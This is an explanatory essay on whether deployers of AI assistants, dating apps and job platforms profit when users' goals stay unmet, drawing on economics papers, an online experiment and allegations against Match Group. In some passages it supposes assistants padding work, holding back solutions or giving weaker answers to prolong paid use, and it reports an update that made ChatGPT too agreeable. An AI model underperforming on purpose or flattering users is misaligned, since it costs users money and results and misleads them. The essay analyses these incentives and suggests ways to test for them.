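# When an AI assistant's deployer profits from the user's goal staying unmet

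## What does it mean for a deployer to profit from an unmet goal?

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that people ask for help with a goal, such as getting a job, a refund or working code. Its deployer is the company that offers the assistant and collects the revenue. Some deployers run the underlying model themselves, and others buy access to it from a model provider. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and also deploy their own assistants, ChatGPT and Claude. Many deployers charge by the month or by the amount of text, or they sell advertising. In each case, a user whose goal is still unmet can bring in more revenue than one who got the result and left. Economists studied the same conflict of interest in garages, dental practices and taxis long before anyone applied the idea to software.

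Suppose a job seeker pays $30 a month for an assistant that finds openings, rewrites applications and suggests people to contact. LinkedIn's Premium Career plan, which unlocks the networking site's AI tools, has a similar price. Tech.co lists it at $29.99 a month, and AARP's *Should You Pay for Help With Your Job Search?* gives a range of $19 to $39 depending on promotions. Colleen Paulson, a career coach, told AARP that a search typically takes six to twelve months at a minimum. If the search takes twelve months instead of six, the deployer collects $360 instead of $180, and gains the difference less the cost of running the assistant. The job seeker loses that $180 in fees and a larger amount in wages, and the employer with the vacancy loses too. If the deployer rents its model, the model provider also earns something from the extra months.

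This incentive alone does not show that LinkedIn or anyone else slows a job search down. Tech.co reports a LinkedIn survey in which Premium users found work twice as fast as users of the free plan, but people who pay for a job search probably also search harder, so the survey is weak evidence. Claims about a deployer's incentive to delay, its product's behavior, and its staff's intentions each need separate evidence.

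### How the method of charging changes the incentive

Under a flat subscription, a deployer earns less from a user who reaches their goal quickly and cancels. But the monthly fee is fixed, and the deployer pays for the computing power that each extra message uses, so the most profitable subscriber keeps paying and rarely opens the app. A flat fee therefore gives the deployer a reason to want the user to take longer to reach the goal, but no reason to prolong a conversation.

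Charging by the token, the unit of text that language models read and write, reverses this. The deployer profits from each further exchange as long as the price per token exceeds its cost, and forgoes that profit when the assistant answers quickly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with a similar charge, a fee for each call to a chatbot. A student who wants to learn may welcome a long conversation, so user and deployer want the same thing, but an engineer who needs one quick answer is worse off. Whether a long conversation is a problem therefore depends on what the user came for.

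Advertising revenue grows with exposure. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company keeps advertisements out of its assistant, argues that they create an incentive to optimise for time spent and frequency of return, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. An advertiser may also pay per sale, in which case the deployer gains by steering the user towards a purchase, possibly a very quick one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in contrasting Claude with assistants that carry advertisements, and its claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong. The company earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and a subscription can also give a deployer a reason to delay.

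A deployer that takes a commission on each transaction loses money when the transaction is delayed. Upwork, a marketplace for contract work, takes a percentage of each contract signed, according to AARP, so it earns nothing from a month without a contract. The remaining worry is the quality of the match, because the deployer earns a second commission if a poor match soon leads to another contract.

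Payment for results ties the fee to a defined outcome. Jack and Jill's *Simple pricing* describes an AI recruiting service that is free for candidates and charges employers 10% of first-year salary only when they make a hire, with a full refund if the employee leaves or is dismissed within three months. On a salary of $80,000 the fee is $8,000, which is more than a $30 monthly subscription would bring in over 22 years. A deployer on those terms has a strong reason to fill jobs quickly. But the employer pays, and the deployer keeps the fee if the hire lasts three months, whether or not it was the job the candidate wanted.

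### A worked illustration

A small model makes the comparison exact. Its numbers are invented and describe no actual company.

A user pays p at the start of each month. During the month the assistant solves the problem with probability s, or the user gives up with probability q, or neither happens and the user pays again. The chance of leaving in any month is s + q, so the average stay is 1/(s + q) months and the average user pays p/(s + q) in fees. A fraction s/(s + q) of users leave because they succeeded, and each of them brings later business worth R: new goals, a renewed subscription, friends who sign up. Adding the two parts gives expected revenue per user:

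V = (p + R·s) / (s + q)

The derivative of V with respect to s, which measures how revenue changes as help improves, is (R·q − p)/(s + q)². The denominator is always positive, so revenue rises with s only when R·q exceeds p.

A user whom the assistant never helps pays p/q in total before giving up. V is a weighted average of this amount and R, the value of a satisfied user's later business, and better help shifts the weight towards R. The deployer therefore gains from better help only if R is greater than p/q.

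With p = $30 and q = 0.1, the hopeless case is worth $300. The table compares a good service, which has a 0.4 probability of solving the problem each month, with a poor one, which has a 0.1 probability.

| What the deployer collects | Good service (s = 0.4) | Poor service (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| $30 a month, no later business | $60 | $150 |
| $30 a month, later business worth $400 | $380 | $350 |
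| $150 on success, no monthly fee | $120 | $75 |

Users of the good service stay two months on average and 80% of them succeed, while users of the poor service stay five months and half succeed. In the first row, users of the poor service pay two and a half times as much as users of the good one.

Companies that deny the conflict are in effect claiming that R is large. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that "less time in the product is a sign it worked" and reasons that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will subscribe for the long term. This is plausible for a general assistant, since the same person has a tax question in April and a broken spreadsheet in May. It is less plausible for a service with one purpose. Planet Money's *The dating app paradox* points out that a dating app loses two customers at once when it makes a successful match. Match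 Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, replied that successful outcomes drive its business because happy users promote its brands. Whether a company profits from an unmet goal depends on how much later business a success brings, and neither company gave a figure for that.

The formula also treats q as fixed, but poor service may well drive people away faster, which is how reputation disciplines a firm. With no later business, revenue depends only on the sum s + q, so cutting s from 0.4 to 0.1 raises revenue unless q rises by at least 0.3. Four users in ten would have to quit each month, up from one in ten, to bring the deployer back to $60. Bad reviews can also reduce the number of people who sign up, which the formula leaves out. The pressure varies between firms. Rasch and Waibel, who studied car repair, found that a garage has more incentive to overcharge when it cares little about its reputation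 or is in financial trouble.

If serving a subscriber costs c a month, the deployer compares R·q with p − c instead of p. When heavy use pushes c above p, the deployer loses money every month the goal stays unmet, so it should want the user to meet the goal quickly or at least leave.

### Why users may not notice

Reputation works only if users can tell good service from bad, and often they can't. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying and learn the quality of wine by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. For example, a customer can usually tell whether a repair was sufficient, but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud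 in Markets for Credence-Goods*). The problem arises because the seller knows more than the buyer and because it is cheaper to get diagnosis and repair from the same place, so whoever decides what the customer needs also profits from supplying it. Darby and Karni argued that competition does not cure this, and that sellers in such markets persistently over-prescribe.

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways a seller can exploit knowing more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. A mechanic overtreats by replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment, overcharges by making the adjustment but billing for a new engine, and undertreats by adjusting an engine that needed replacing. An AI assistant could do a version of each. It could take ten rounds of revision where one would do, bill for computation the user never sees,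 or offer weak job leads when better ones were available.

Undertreatment should be the easiest to catch, because the car still won't start. It is harder to detect in a job search, because even a good search fails in most months. In the illustration, a job seeker who never gives up has a 36% chance of being out of work after two months with the good service and an 81% chance with the poor one. One person's failure to find work in that time is therefore weak evidence of which service they have. The deployer can easily measure the difference from its records of many thousands of searches.

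Dulleck and Kerschbamer also give three conditions under which a market keeps experts honest without outside help. Customers must be alike, diagnosis and treatment must be so closely tied that the customer in effect stays with whoever made the diagnosis, and the customer must either be able to verify which treatment the expert provided or have a claim against an expert who does too little. AI assistants meet these conditions poorly. Their users differ widely, most users cannot check what the software did on their behalf, and an ordinary monthly subscription includes no refund for someone who is still looking for work.

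This kind of conduct is difficult to measure because the researcher must know what the customer needed. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) solved this by sending one patient, with the same X-ray, to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. He had a superficial lesion confined to the enamel, which didn't need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended fillings anyway, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

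The experiment shows that the advice was wrong, but it gives weaker evidence of why. A greedy dentist and an over-cautious one would write the same estimate, and the dentists recommended treating 13 different teeth, which looks partly like plain error. The best clue to motive is that dentists with more free capacity were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. The chance of such a recommendation fell by more than a percentage point for each additional day a patient had to wait for the next appointment. This is only a correlation, though, and bad dentists may have fewer bookings.

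The capacity finding is relevant to AI deployers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the fixed part of a taxi fare discourages detours because it gives drivers a reason to finish one ride and start another. A driver has one cab and a dentist has one chair, so a customer who stays longer displaces the next. An AI deployer can usually serve the next user without finishing with the last, so unless computing power is short, it is like a dentist who always has free appointments.

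Moral hazard differs from the credence goods problem in that it concerns what the deployer does rather than what the user needs. It arises when one party pays another for conduct that it cannot observe and therefore, as Holmstrom (1979) explained in *Moral hazard and observability*, cannot write into a contract. One of his examples fits a repairman whose unseen effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner cannot pay for effort, so the contract pays more the longer the machine runs. The drawback is that the repairman then carries the risk of bad luck. Holmstrom also proved that, in his model, any further information about the effort, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. A monthly fee for a job search does the opposite of the repairman's contract, since the payments continue until the user finds a job.

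### Deliberate delay, neglect and a misleading metric

A deployer can profit from unmet goals without anyone there deciding that it should.

Deliberate delay means somebody knew of a way to meet users' goals sooner and held it back, or made the product worse, for revenue. Proving it requires evidence of both the knowledge and the motive. Internal messages, testimony, a test result followed by a recorded decision to keep the slower version, or written instructions for the assistant to hold back a solution it already has would count. Even very slow service would not be enough on its own.

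Neglect is harder to see than sabotage. Engineers simply work on whatever the company rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong pay for those parts draws effort away from the rest. Its examples include teachers who drill for standardised tests at the expense of curiosity, and factory workers on piece rates who produce more goods of lower quality. If renewals are easy to count and met goals are not, a company can leave a better matching system unbuilt for years. Evidence of neglect would be a pattern in budgets and priorities, such as known fixes being left undone while billing faults are repaired within days. Stronger evidence would be a company's success-fee product improving faster than its subscription product at the same task.

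The third possibility is a metric that favours delay without anyone noticing. A team picks a reasonable measure, such as return visits, and keeps whichever version of the assistant scores best on it. People may return because the assistant is useful or because yesterday's answer didn't work, and the metric counts both visits the same way. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. In the same statement, it describes a related failure. An update in early 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable, so the company withdrew it and changed how it uses feedback to measure more than whether people liked an answer in the moment. That case involved flattery, not delay, but it shows that a company can train a model towards the wrong thing by using a signal that looked sensible. To demonstrate the same for delay, a researcher would need the definition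 of the metric and an experiment in which the higher-scoring version met fewer goals or met them later. If managers saw that result and shipped the version anyway, the delay would be deliberate.

An outsider without access to company records can still use the dental researchers' method by giving an assistant tasks whose shortest solution is known and counting the unnecessary steps. Running the same tasks under two pricing methods would show whether pricing affects that count, but not which of the three explanations is right.

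## When does a matching platform earn more by delaying a match?

A successful match probably brings a dating app or job board little later business, so the revenue formula above implies that delaying the match should earn the platform more. Economists who have modelled these markets in more detail disagree about whether it does. Their answers depend mostly on how the platform can charge and on when users find out whether a match is good.

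A matching platform introduces members of two groups to each other, such as workers and employers. A mismatch is an introduction to someone less suitable than another person the platform could have chosen. The usual benchmark is assortative matching, which pairs the most desirable people on one side with the most desirable on the other, and so on down the ranking. If desirable people gain more than others from a desirable partner, this arrangement produces the greatest total value.

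### A monopolist that knows its users

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2024) models a platform with no competitors. Every user has a type, a number that measures how desirable they are to everyone on the other side, and each partner values a match at the product of the two types. The platform knows everyone's type. In each period it charges active users a fee or shows them advertisements, then introduces each of them to one person. If both accept, they leave together for good. If either refuses, both can stay for another period, in which they pay or see advertisements again and meet someone else. Some users also leave for other reasons, such as meeting someone at work.

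In a steady state, as many users leave in each period as arrive. For any one type of user this gives

f = (β − (1 − δ)Σm) / δ

Here f is the number of users of that type on the platform at the start of a period, β is the number who arrive each period, and δ is the probability that a user drops out for outside reasons during a period. The number of introductions to a particular type of partner that both people would accept is m, and Σ adds these up over all types of partner. Only users who have not dropped out can match, so (1 − δ)Σm users leave with a partner.

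Suppose 100 users arrive each month and δ is 0.1. If the platform finds everyone an acceptable partner in their first month, 10 drop out and 90 leave in matches, so f is (100 − 90)/0.1 = 100. If only 50 a month leave in matches, f rises to (100 − 50)/0.1 = 500. Departures still equal arrivals, since 50 of the 500 drop out and 50 match, but the number of users who pay each month rises from 90 to 450. At $10 each, monthly revenue rises from $900 to $4,500.

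That comparison keeps the fee at $10. Suppose a match is worth $90 to each user. A platform that matches people in their first month could charge up to $90 and collect $8,100 a month. On the slow platform, a new user has a 50% chance of ever finding a match and pays the fee 4.5 times on average, so nobody who understands the odds would join at more than $10. Delay therefore multiplies revenue by five if the fee has to stay at $10, but cuts it by nearly half if the platform can charge what a quick match is worth.

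The revised version of the paper, Gieselmann's *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2025), proves this more generally. When the two sides of the market are alike and the platform can charge each type as high a fee as it likes, immediate assortative matching is the most profitable policy. If the platform can't charge enough, it gains by arranging some meetings that will fail. Gieselmann's example of such a limit is Apple's $999.99 cap on an in-app purchase, which is less than a tenth of what traditional matchmakers charge.

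### Why better data can mean a longer search

To keep people searching, a platform has to arrange introductions that someone will refuse, while leaving users enough hope to pay for another month. Random introductions do this badly because they sometimes pair two people who accept each other and leave the platform. A platform with data on its users can tell in advance who will refuse whom. Gieselmann shows that, outside a few coincidental cases, a platform earns more by using its data on users' types than by matching at random. The same data would let it match everyone immediately, so whether users gain from the data depends on the pricing.

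The numbers in this two-type example are invented, but the behavior follows from Gieselmann's formulas when hardly anyone drops out for outside reasons. Desirable users have a type of 20 and ordinary users a type of 10, so a match is worth $400 to each person if both are desirable, $200 if only one is, and $100 if neither is. Four desirable and nine ordinary users join each side every month, and the platform must charge them all the same monthly fee.

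The platform charges $20 a month. Only 10% of desirable users' introductions are to each other, although random matching from the same pool would make it 47%. Desirable users refuse everyone else, so they wait ten months on average and pay $200. A desirable partner is worth $400 to them, so after fees they are exactly as well off as if they had settled for an ordinary partner, and they are only just willing to wait. Ordinary users meet each other in 20% of their introductions, so they wait five months on average and pay $100, the full value of the match to them. The rest of their introductions are to desirable users, who the platform knows will turn them down.

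| How the platform charges | Who gets a match, and when | Monthly revenue from each side |
|---|---|---|
| One payment: $400 if desirable, $100 if ordinary | Everyone, at once | $2,500 |
| One payment of $100 from everyone | Everyone, at once | $1,300 |
| One payment of $400 from everyone | Desirable users only, at once | $1,600 |
| $20 a month from everyone | Everyone, after ten or five months | $1,700 |

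Delay here lets the platform charge some users more in total at the same monthly rate. Desirable users wait twice as long as ordinary ones, so they pay twice as much. The platform earns more this way than it would from any single one-off price, but much less than it would from setting a separate price for each user.

In this example everyone ends up with a partner of their own type, so a researcher who examined only the final couples would find nothing wrong. Gieselmann finds that the loss from waiting is largest in cases like this one, where the sorting is perfect. If the two types arrive in more equal numbers, the platform earns more by letting some desirable users settle for ordinary partners, so the final pairs are worse as well as late.

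### Why a platform would charge this way

A platform that could collect $2,500 has no obvious reason to accept $1,700. The 2024 paper gives two explanations for why platforms keep using pricing that rewards delay. The 2025 version adds the explanation in the table, which is that platforms often can't set a separate price for every type of user.

Targeted advertising is one of the original explanations for why a platform would delay a match. Many people who won't pay a fee will look at advertisements. Each extra advertisement on a visit brings in less revenue for the annoyance it causes, so the platform prefers to show a few on each of many visits rather than many on one. In a numerical example with three desirable users for every eight ordinary ones, Gieselmann finds that advertising earns about two and a half times as much as personal fees. The advertisements have to bring in at least $1.43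 for each dollar's worth of annoyance they cause, and the example assumes roughly $3.70. It therefore shows that advertising can earn more than fees, but not how often it does.

The other is overconfidence. An ordinary user who believes they are desirable refuses other ordinary users, and desirable users refuse them. They keep paying until they leave for outside reasons, after 20 periods on average if δ is 1/20. Such a user accepts a monthly fee because they expect a short search, but ends up paying a total they would have rejected as a single price. Gieselmann calculates the share of overconfident users above which fees per period earn more than personalized one-off prices. If one user in four is desirable, the threshold is 4.7% of users when δ is 1/20 and 13.7% when δ is 1/10. The formula in the 2025 version gives lower thresholds for the same numbers, about 1.9% and 4.2%.

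These thresholds are small enough to be plausible. Gieselmann cites research on unemployed people, who overestimate how soon they will find work and do not lower their expectations enough as the months pass. But the calculation also relies on the strong assumption that the platform can tell from its data exactly which users are overconfident and steer their introductions accordingly.

A platform can also have a good reason to delay a promising match. *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms* (Ikegami, 2026) shows that matching the best pairs too early can leave the remaining users with poorer options and lower the total value of matches over time. Evidence that a platform could have made an introduction sooner therefore doesn't show that it waited for the fees.

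### When couples discover the quality of the match later

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models preferences differently. Nobody is more desirable than anyone else, but people have different tastes, which the model places around a circle. The closer two people are on the circle, the better they suit each other. The platform knows only whether two people are within a certain distance, and it introduces those who are. The couple know no more than that when they leave together. Over time they discover how well they suit each other, and then either stay together for good or separate and pay to return, since only the first match is free.

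This platform earns nothing from a couple who stay together. If a fraction γ of matches last, the average user has 1/γ − 1 failed matches before a lasting one. If the platform charges a fee of φ for each return, it collects (1/γ − 1)φ per user. The average user pays once if half of matches last and three times if a quarter last.

Faster search raises this revenue. When starting again is quick, people with a mediocre partner are more willing to leave, so fewer matches last and more users come back. Better information about fit also makes a new search more attractive, but it removes the least suitable candidates, so more couples are happy enough to stay. Antler and colleagues prove that the second effect is larger, so more matches last, fewer users return, and revenue falls.

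Solving the model's equilibrium condition for an invented case shows roughly how large the effects are. In this case, users meet one candidate a year on average, discount the future at 10% a year and consider the fee equal to half a year with an ideal partner. The least suitable candidate the platform will introduce offers half the happiness of an ideal partner, and a couple's uncertainty about their fit shrinks at a continuous rate of 100% a year. About 69% of matches last, and 100 users make a total of 44 paid returns. If search becomes twice as fast, 59% of matches last and the returns rise to 68. If search speed is unchanged but the platform learns enough to exclude anyone offering less than 60% of the happiness of an ideal partner, 79% of matches last and the returns fall to 27.

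These figures hold the fee constant. In practice the platform would adjust it, but Antler and colleagues show that this does not reverse either result. They also show that users gain from both faster search and better information, and that when people are patient enough, the most profitable fee falls after either improvement. So the platform and its users both want faster search, but only the users want better information. The platform has no reason to pay for research on predicting fit more accurately, and it may have a reason not to use predictions it can already make.

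Users in Gieselmann's market wait too long for an introduction they will accept. In this model, introductions come quickly, but too many lead to relationships that end, so users' goals stay unmet. Counting the days until a user's first match would therefore detect only the problem in Gieselmann's market.

### When users choose from a menu

Wittbrodt (2025, revised 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that mismatch lowers the platform's revenue even if only unmatched users pay. In this model, users know their own types but the platform does not. The platform sells a menu of search options, and users reveal something about themselves by what they choose.

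In the market in the table above, the platform could offer a basic option that leads to ordinary partners and a premium option that leads to desirable ones. It can charge $100 for basic, the most an ordinary user would pay. A desirable user who bought basic would get a match worth $200 for $100, a gain of $100. Premium must give that user at least the same gain, so the platform can charge up to $300 for it. Four premium and nine basic sales bring in $2,100 a month from each side. That is less than the $2,500 the platform could collect if it knew everyone's type but more than the $1,700 it earned from delay, and nobody has to wait.

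Suppose the platform introduces a mismatch, so that one of the four desirable users who arrive each month gets an ordinary partner. The basic option improves slightly, and its price can rise to $111. The premium option is worth $50 less, but the platform has to cut its price by more than that, to $239, because desirable users also find basic a little more tempting. Revenue falls from $2,100 to $1,956 because premium buyers care more about their partner's type than basic buyers do, so the platform loses more on premium than it gains on basic.

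Charging users only while they are still searching doesn't make delay more profitable, provided they can foresee how long the search will take. The platform could charge $300 for an introduction this month, or $30 a month for a search that lasts ten months on average. The slower search brings in no more money, and an impatient user would pay less for it. Users' willingness to pay limits the total, and mismatch reduces it among those who pay the most.

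Wittbrodt's model also has a "no-holdout" condition. Read plainly, holding out means turning down an acceptable partner in the hope of a better one. Gieselmann's platform depends on this, since its desirable users refuse nine introductions in ten. If nobody holds out, a platform cannot prolong a search by arranging refusals, and has to make its money from the value of the matches it sells. The condition also stops a desirable user in a market with some mismatch from buying the cheap option on the menu, refusing every ordinary partner and waiting for one of the few desirable ones. On this reading, the condition is a strong assumption for dating apps, where users mostly refuse people.

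### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

Gieselmann's and Wittbrodt's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Gieselmann's model, when the platform can charge each type any price, immediate assortative matching is the most profitable option, even though the platform knows everything about its users and collects a fee for each period of search. So full information and a per-period fee aren't enough to make delay profitable. There must also be some obstacle to charging more for a better or faster match. Wittbrodt's menu removes much of that obstacle. With a single price for everyone, the platform can collect more from some users only by keeping them searching longer.

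Whether users foresee the delay matters nearly as much. Users who correctly expect a slow service will pay less for it, which makes delay unprofitable when prices are flexible. Overconfident users don't lower what they are willing to pay, so the platform can profit from delaying their matches even when it has a full range of prices available.

In Antler and colleagues' model, the platform can choose its fee freely but still does not want better information, because it charges users only when they return for another match. However high the fee, a couple who stay together after their free first match pay nothing, so the platform cannot share in the value of a good first match. Charging for the first match according to how likely it is to last would weaken this result.

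Antler and colleagues also disagree with Gieselmann about speed, because the platforms in their models charge for different things. Gieselmann's platform earns more for every extra period of search. The platform in Antler and colleagues charges once for each return, so a slow search only makes returning less attractive. They argue that a monthly subscription would lead to the same results, because the platform would raise its monthly price as searches became shorter. But if the platform also earns advertising revenue for each moment a user spends searching, doubling the speed of search halves that revenue from each round. Antler and colleagues claim that their results hold only when advertising revenue is sufficiently small. A platform that depends on advertising is therefore closer to Gieselmann's model.

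### Competition and patience

The analysis so far assumes a single platform. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, study how competition affects the quality of the matching technology that companies offer. Two of them explain the results for general readers in the INSEAD Knowledge article *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*. A monopolist that charges a subscription has less reason to perfect its technology when users value the service highly, because it loses more in fees each time a customer leaves. Strong competition keeps margins low, so a company loses less when a customer leaves and gains more by attracting customers with a better service.

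This seems to contradict Gieselmann's finding that more power over prices leads to better matching, but the two kinds of power are different. Gieselmann's platform can collect the whole value of a match in one payment, after which it gains nothing more from the customer. The monopolist in Wu and colleagues' paper earns a high fee repeatedly for as long as the customer stays. INSEAD Knowledge recommends commissions or, where those are impractical, a large up-front fee covering a long period, which is close to Gieselmann's efficient case. It notes that some expensive matchmakers already work this way.

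Competition helps less when users are patient. People who want a partner soon will pay extra for a service that finds one quickly, while people in no hurry will stay with a cheaper, less effective one. Wu and colleagues find that competing matchmakers choose worse technology when users are patient. Gieselmann's advertising result is consistent with this, because delay is attractive to a platform only when users are unlikely to drop out while they wait.

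Network effects, the benefits users get from other users being there, give a platform another reason to keep people. When a matched user leaves, everyone else has one fewer potential partner. Wu and colleagues find that this typically makes a platform hold on to users and match them less precisely. Some of those users benefit from the larger pool, so here too extra months of fees are not the only motive for slower matching.

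The INSEAD article also reports a case of this incentive at work. A senior recruiting executive complained to its authors that the firm's good matching technology was sending satisfied clients away faster than the sales team could replace them, and the firm then experimented with a less effective technology. If the account is accurate, the firm did this deliberately, but it is a single anecdote about an unnamed firm, and the article does not say how the experiment turned out. The article also says explicitly that it is not accusing matchmaking firms in general of providing bad technology on purpose.

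A platform that earns commissions on matches can still reduce matching if it also sells other things. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) studies intermediaries that charge for successful hires and can also sell preferential treatment. In an experiment with 465,000 employers on a large job platform, advertisements moved workers with premium memberships to the top of the search results. Employers gave more attention to those workers, and overall hiring fell by 0.9%. The effect was small, but it could occur without anyone intending to delay a match.

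### What carries over to an AI assistant

An AI recruiter that introduces candidates to employers is a matching platform, so these models apply to it as well as they do to a job board. For an assistant that repairs code or drafts a tax return, only some of their assumptions hold, because it has just one group of users.

The steady-state equation also applies to AI assistants. If "leaves in a match" becomes "leaves with the problem solved", the equation describes any service that people stop using once they succeed. The restriction on prices applies too, often in a stronger form. A $30 subscription costs the same whether the user wants to fix a hobby website or recover a $50,000 debt, so the deployer can't charge more for solving the valuable problem quickly. More expensive plans help a little, but they usually offer more use or a better model rather than a faster result.

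A dating app can make people wait by introducing them to someone who will say no, and the app need not look responsible. Gieselmann points out that ordinary shopping has no equivalent, because a store never turns away a customer who is willing to buy. This tactic mostly does not carry over to AI assistants either. To delay a user, a coding assistant would have to give a worse answer or ask an unnecessary question itself, and a tester who already knows the solution could catch it. Assistants that deal with third parties fall in between. If an assistant sends a job application to an unsuitable employer, the rejection comes from the employer.

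AI assistants also lack the network effects that Wu and colleagues describe. One person's unfinished spreadsheet is of no use to the next user, so the deployer has no reason to keep people around for each other's sake. But the deployer has more freedom to treat users differently, because it could slow down one user without affecting anyone else. A matching platform that makes one person wait has to find partners for the failed introductions, and its mix of users limits what it can arrange.

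Antler and colleagues extend their argument to markets with only one active side, where people buy things whose quality they learn through use. Much of what an assistant produces fits that description. A program may pass its first test and fail a week later, bringing the user back. If the deployer bills by the token, each return brings in more money, much like the fee for rejoining the dating platform. Under a flat subscription, a return only adds to the deployer's computing costs unless it leads to another month's payment. None of the dating models includes a similar cost for serving an active user.

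These models also leave out repeat business. In Gieselmann's model, couples never come back, and neither do successful couples in Antler and colleagues' model. That assumption is reasonable for marriage and roughly right for an assistant that only finds jobs, but not for a general assistant. The more easily users can switch to a rival assistant, the more repeat business matters.

Delay may be a worse problem with AI assistants than the models suggest, because users may be less able to foresee it. In Gieselmann's model, all users except the overconfident understand the platform's policy and pay less if it is slow. The case for the menu also depends on users doing this. But an assistant's work is often a credence good, and users who can't tell a slow assistant from a hard problem have no reason to pay less for the slow one. The deployer then avoids the loss of revenue that makes delay a bad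 policy in the more reassuring models.

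## Have dating apps and search engines acted on this incentive?

Dating apps and search engines faced this incentive long before AI assistants did, so they are a good place to look for companies that acted on it. Several sources show that worse service can raise revenue, at least for a while, but far fewer show a company making its service worse on purpose. The most revealing sources are emails between Google executives, which became public only because the US government sued the company over a different issue.

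### A matchmaker that wants its users back

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2019) measures how much harm a self-interested matching service could do. It compares a "fair" algorithm, which maximises the total benefit to users, with a "selfish" one, which maximises the number of users who come back for another match.

The selfish algorithm needs an estimate of how satisfaction affects the chance of returning. Let u be a user's satisfaction with a match, from 0 to 1. The paper assumes that nobody returns at either end of the scale, because a user with u = 0 gives up on the service and a user with u = 1 no longer needs it. In its simplest example, the chance of returning is

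q(u) = u(1 − u)

This peaks at u = 0.5, so a selfish service does best when every user is half satisfied. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that, with this q, users as a group get at least 18% of the benefit they would get from the fair algorithm, however many users there are. This guarantee is weak because it allows a loss of up to 82%.

Real people may not follow that curve, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which the selfish algorithm learned from people's choices. They recruited 287 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game about mining planets. In each group of six, the fair algorithm served three players and the selfish algorithm served the other three. Players received one of 13 planets and saw how much they earned from it that round. The payment varied from round to round, so players needed several rounds to learn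 whether a planet was good. The algorithms had each planet's average payment from the start.

The game lasted ten rounds. After each round, players could stay on their planet, ask for a new planet, or go home with 6 cents for every round they hadn't played. These choices stand for continuing to date someone, going back to the app, and giving up on the app. The selfish algorithm updated its estimate of q during the game.

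The researchers ran the game with good planets scarce, moderately common and plentiful. In all three versions, players earned more on average with the fair algorithm. The gap was largest when good planets were scarce, when they earned up to twice as much. The selfish algorithm served players worse than random assignment would have, but it produced at least 50% more requests for a new planet. About the same share of players went home early under both algorithms.

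When good planets were scarce, the selfish algorithm's players earned on average exactly what they would have received by going home at the start. The researchers had not given the algorithm any information about the 6 cents, and it reached that level by learning which payments led people to ask for another planet. A company that trained a matching algorithm only to increase return visits could get the same result without anyone deciding to give users poor matches.

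The game left out much of what protects users in practice. It was short, only pennies were at stake, and players had no rival service to try and no friends to warn them. The paper's theory suggests that when users who switch to a competitor rarely come back, a selfish service does best by making its users as satisfied as possible. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can make mediocre matches profitable without driving people away, but it did not involve a dating company.

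### The charges against Match Group and Bumble

Groundwork Collaborative's *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026) argues that companies have "engineered" dating apps to prevent good matches because failed connections are more profitable. Groundwork is a progressive policy group that wants tighter regulation of the apps. It mainly accuses Bumble and Match Group. Match Group gets more than 98% of its revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases.

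In one of its most specific charges, Groundwork says Hinge is deliberately putting the best matches out of reach. The app places some especially promising profiles in a separate feed called Standouts, and users have to send a "rose" to contact these people. Users get one free rose a week, and three more cost $9.99.

That is a fair description for someone who can't afford roses. But Hinge earns this money by selling access to a better match, not because a match failed. The rose resembles the premium option on Wittbrodt's menu, where charging more for desirable partners gave the platform a reason to match people well. Selling roses would be closer to delaying matches if roses rarely worked and people kept buying them, but Groundwork has no data on how often they work.

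Groundwork also objects that Hinge, whose slogan is "designed to be deleted", offers discounts to people who commit for six months. The offer does fit poorly with the slogan, but a monthly plan gives Hinge more reason to delay a user's success. Once someone has paid for six months, Hinge gains no further subscription fees by keeping them single for the first five.

According to the report, Tinder Plus cost $9.99 a month for users under 30 when it launched in 2015 and now costs $24.99, while Bumble's cheapest plan has gone from $9.99 to $29.99 since 2016. These increases may well reflect market power, but they don't show that the apps provide bad matches, because a company can also charge too much for good ones.

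Many users also suspect "shadowbanning", in which an app hides a user's profile from others without telling the user, but keeps charging them. Groundwork reports that the companies deny doing this, and calls the practice "unfalsifiable". Outsiders can't confirm either the accusation or the denial, because weeks without matches could result from shadowbanning, a change in the ranking algorithm or bad luck, and only the company's records would show which.

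The accusation with the most official backing is that Match.com used fraudulent profiles to sell subscriptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company over this in 2019. According to Groundwork's account of the complaint, more than half of the messages and "likes" that free users received between 2013 and 2016 came from accounts that Match had already flagged as fraudulent. Match settled for $14 million in August 2025. If the FTC was right, Match sold subscriptions using messages and likes that it had good reason to think were fake. Gieselmann's platform does something similar when it arranges introductions that it knows will fail. But a settlement is not a court finding, and the complaint was about how Match attracted subscribers, so it is little evidence of how well the company matched them afterwards.

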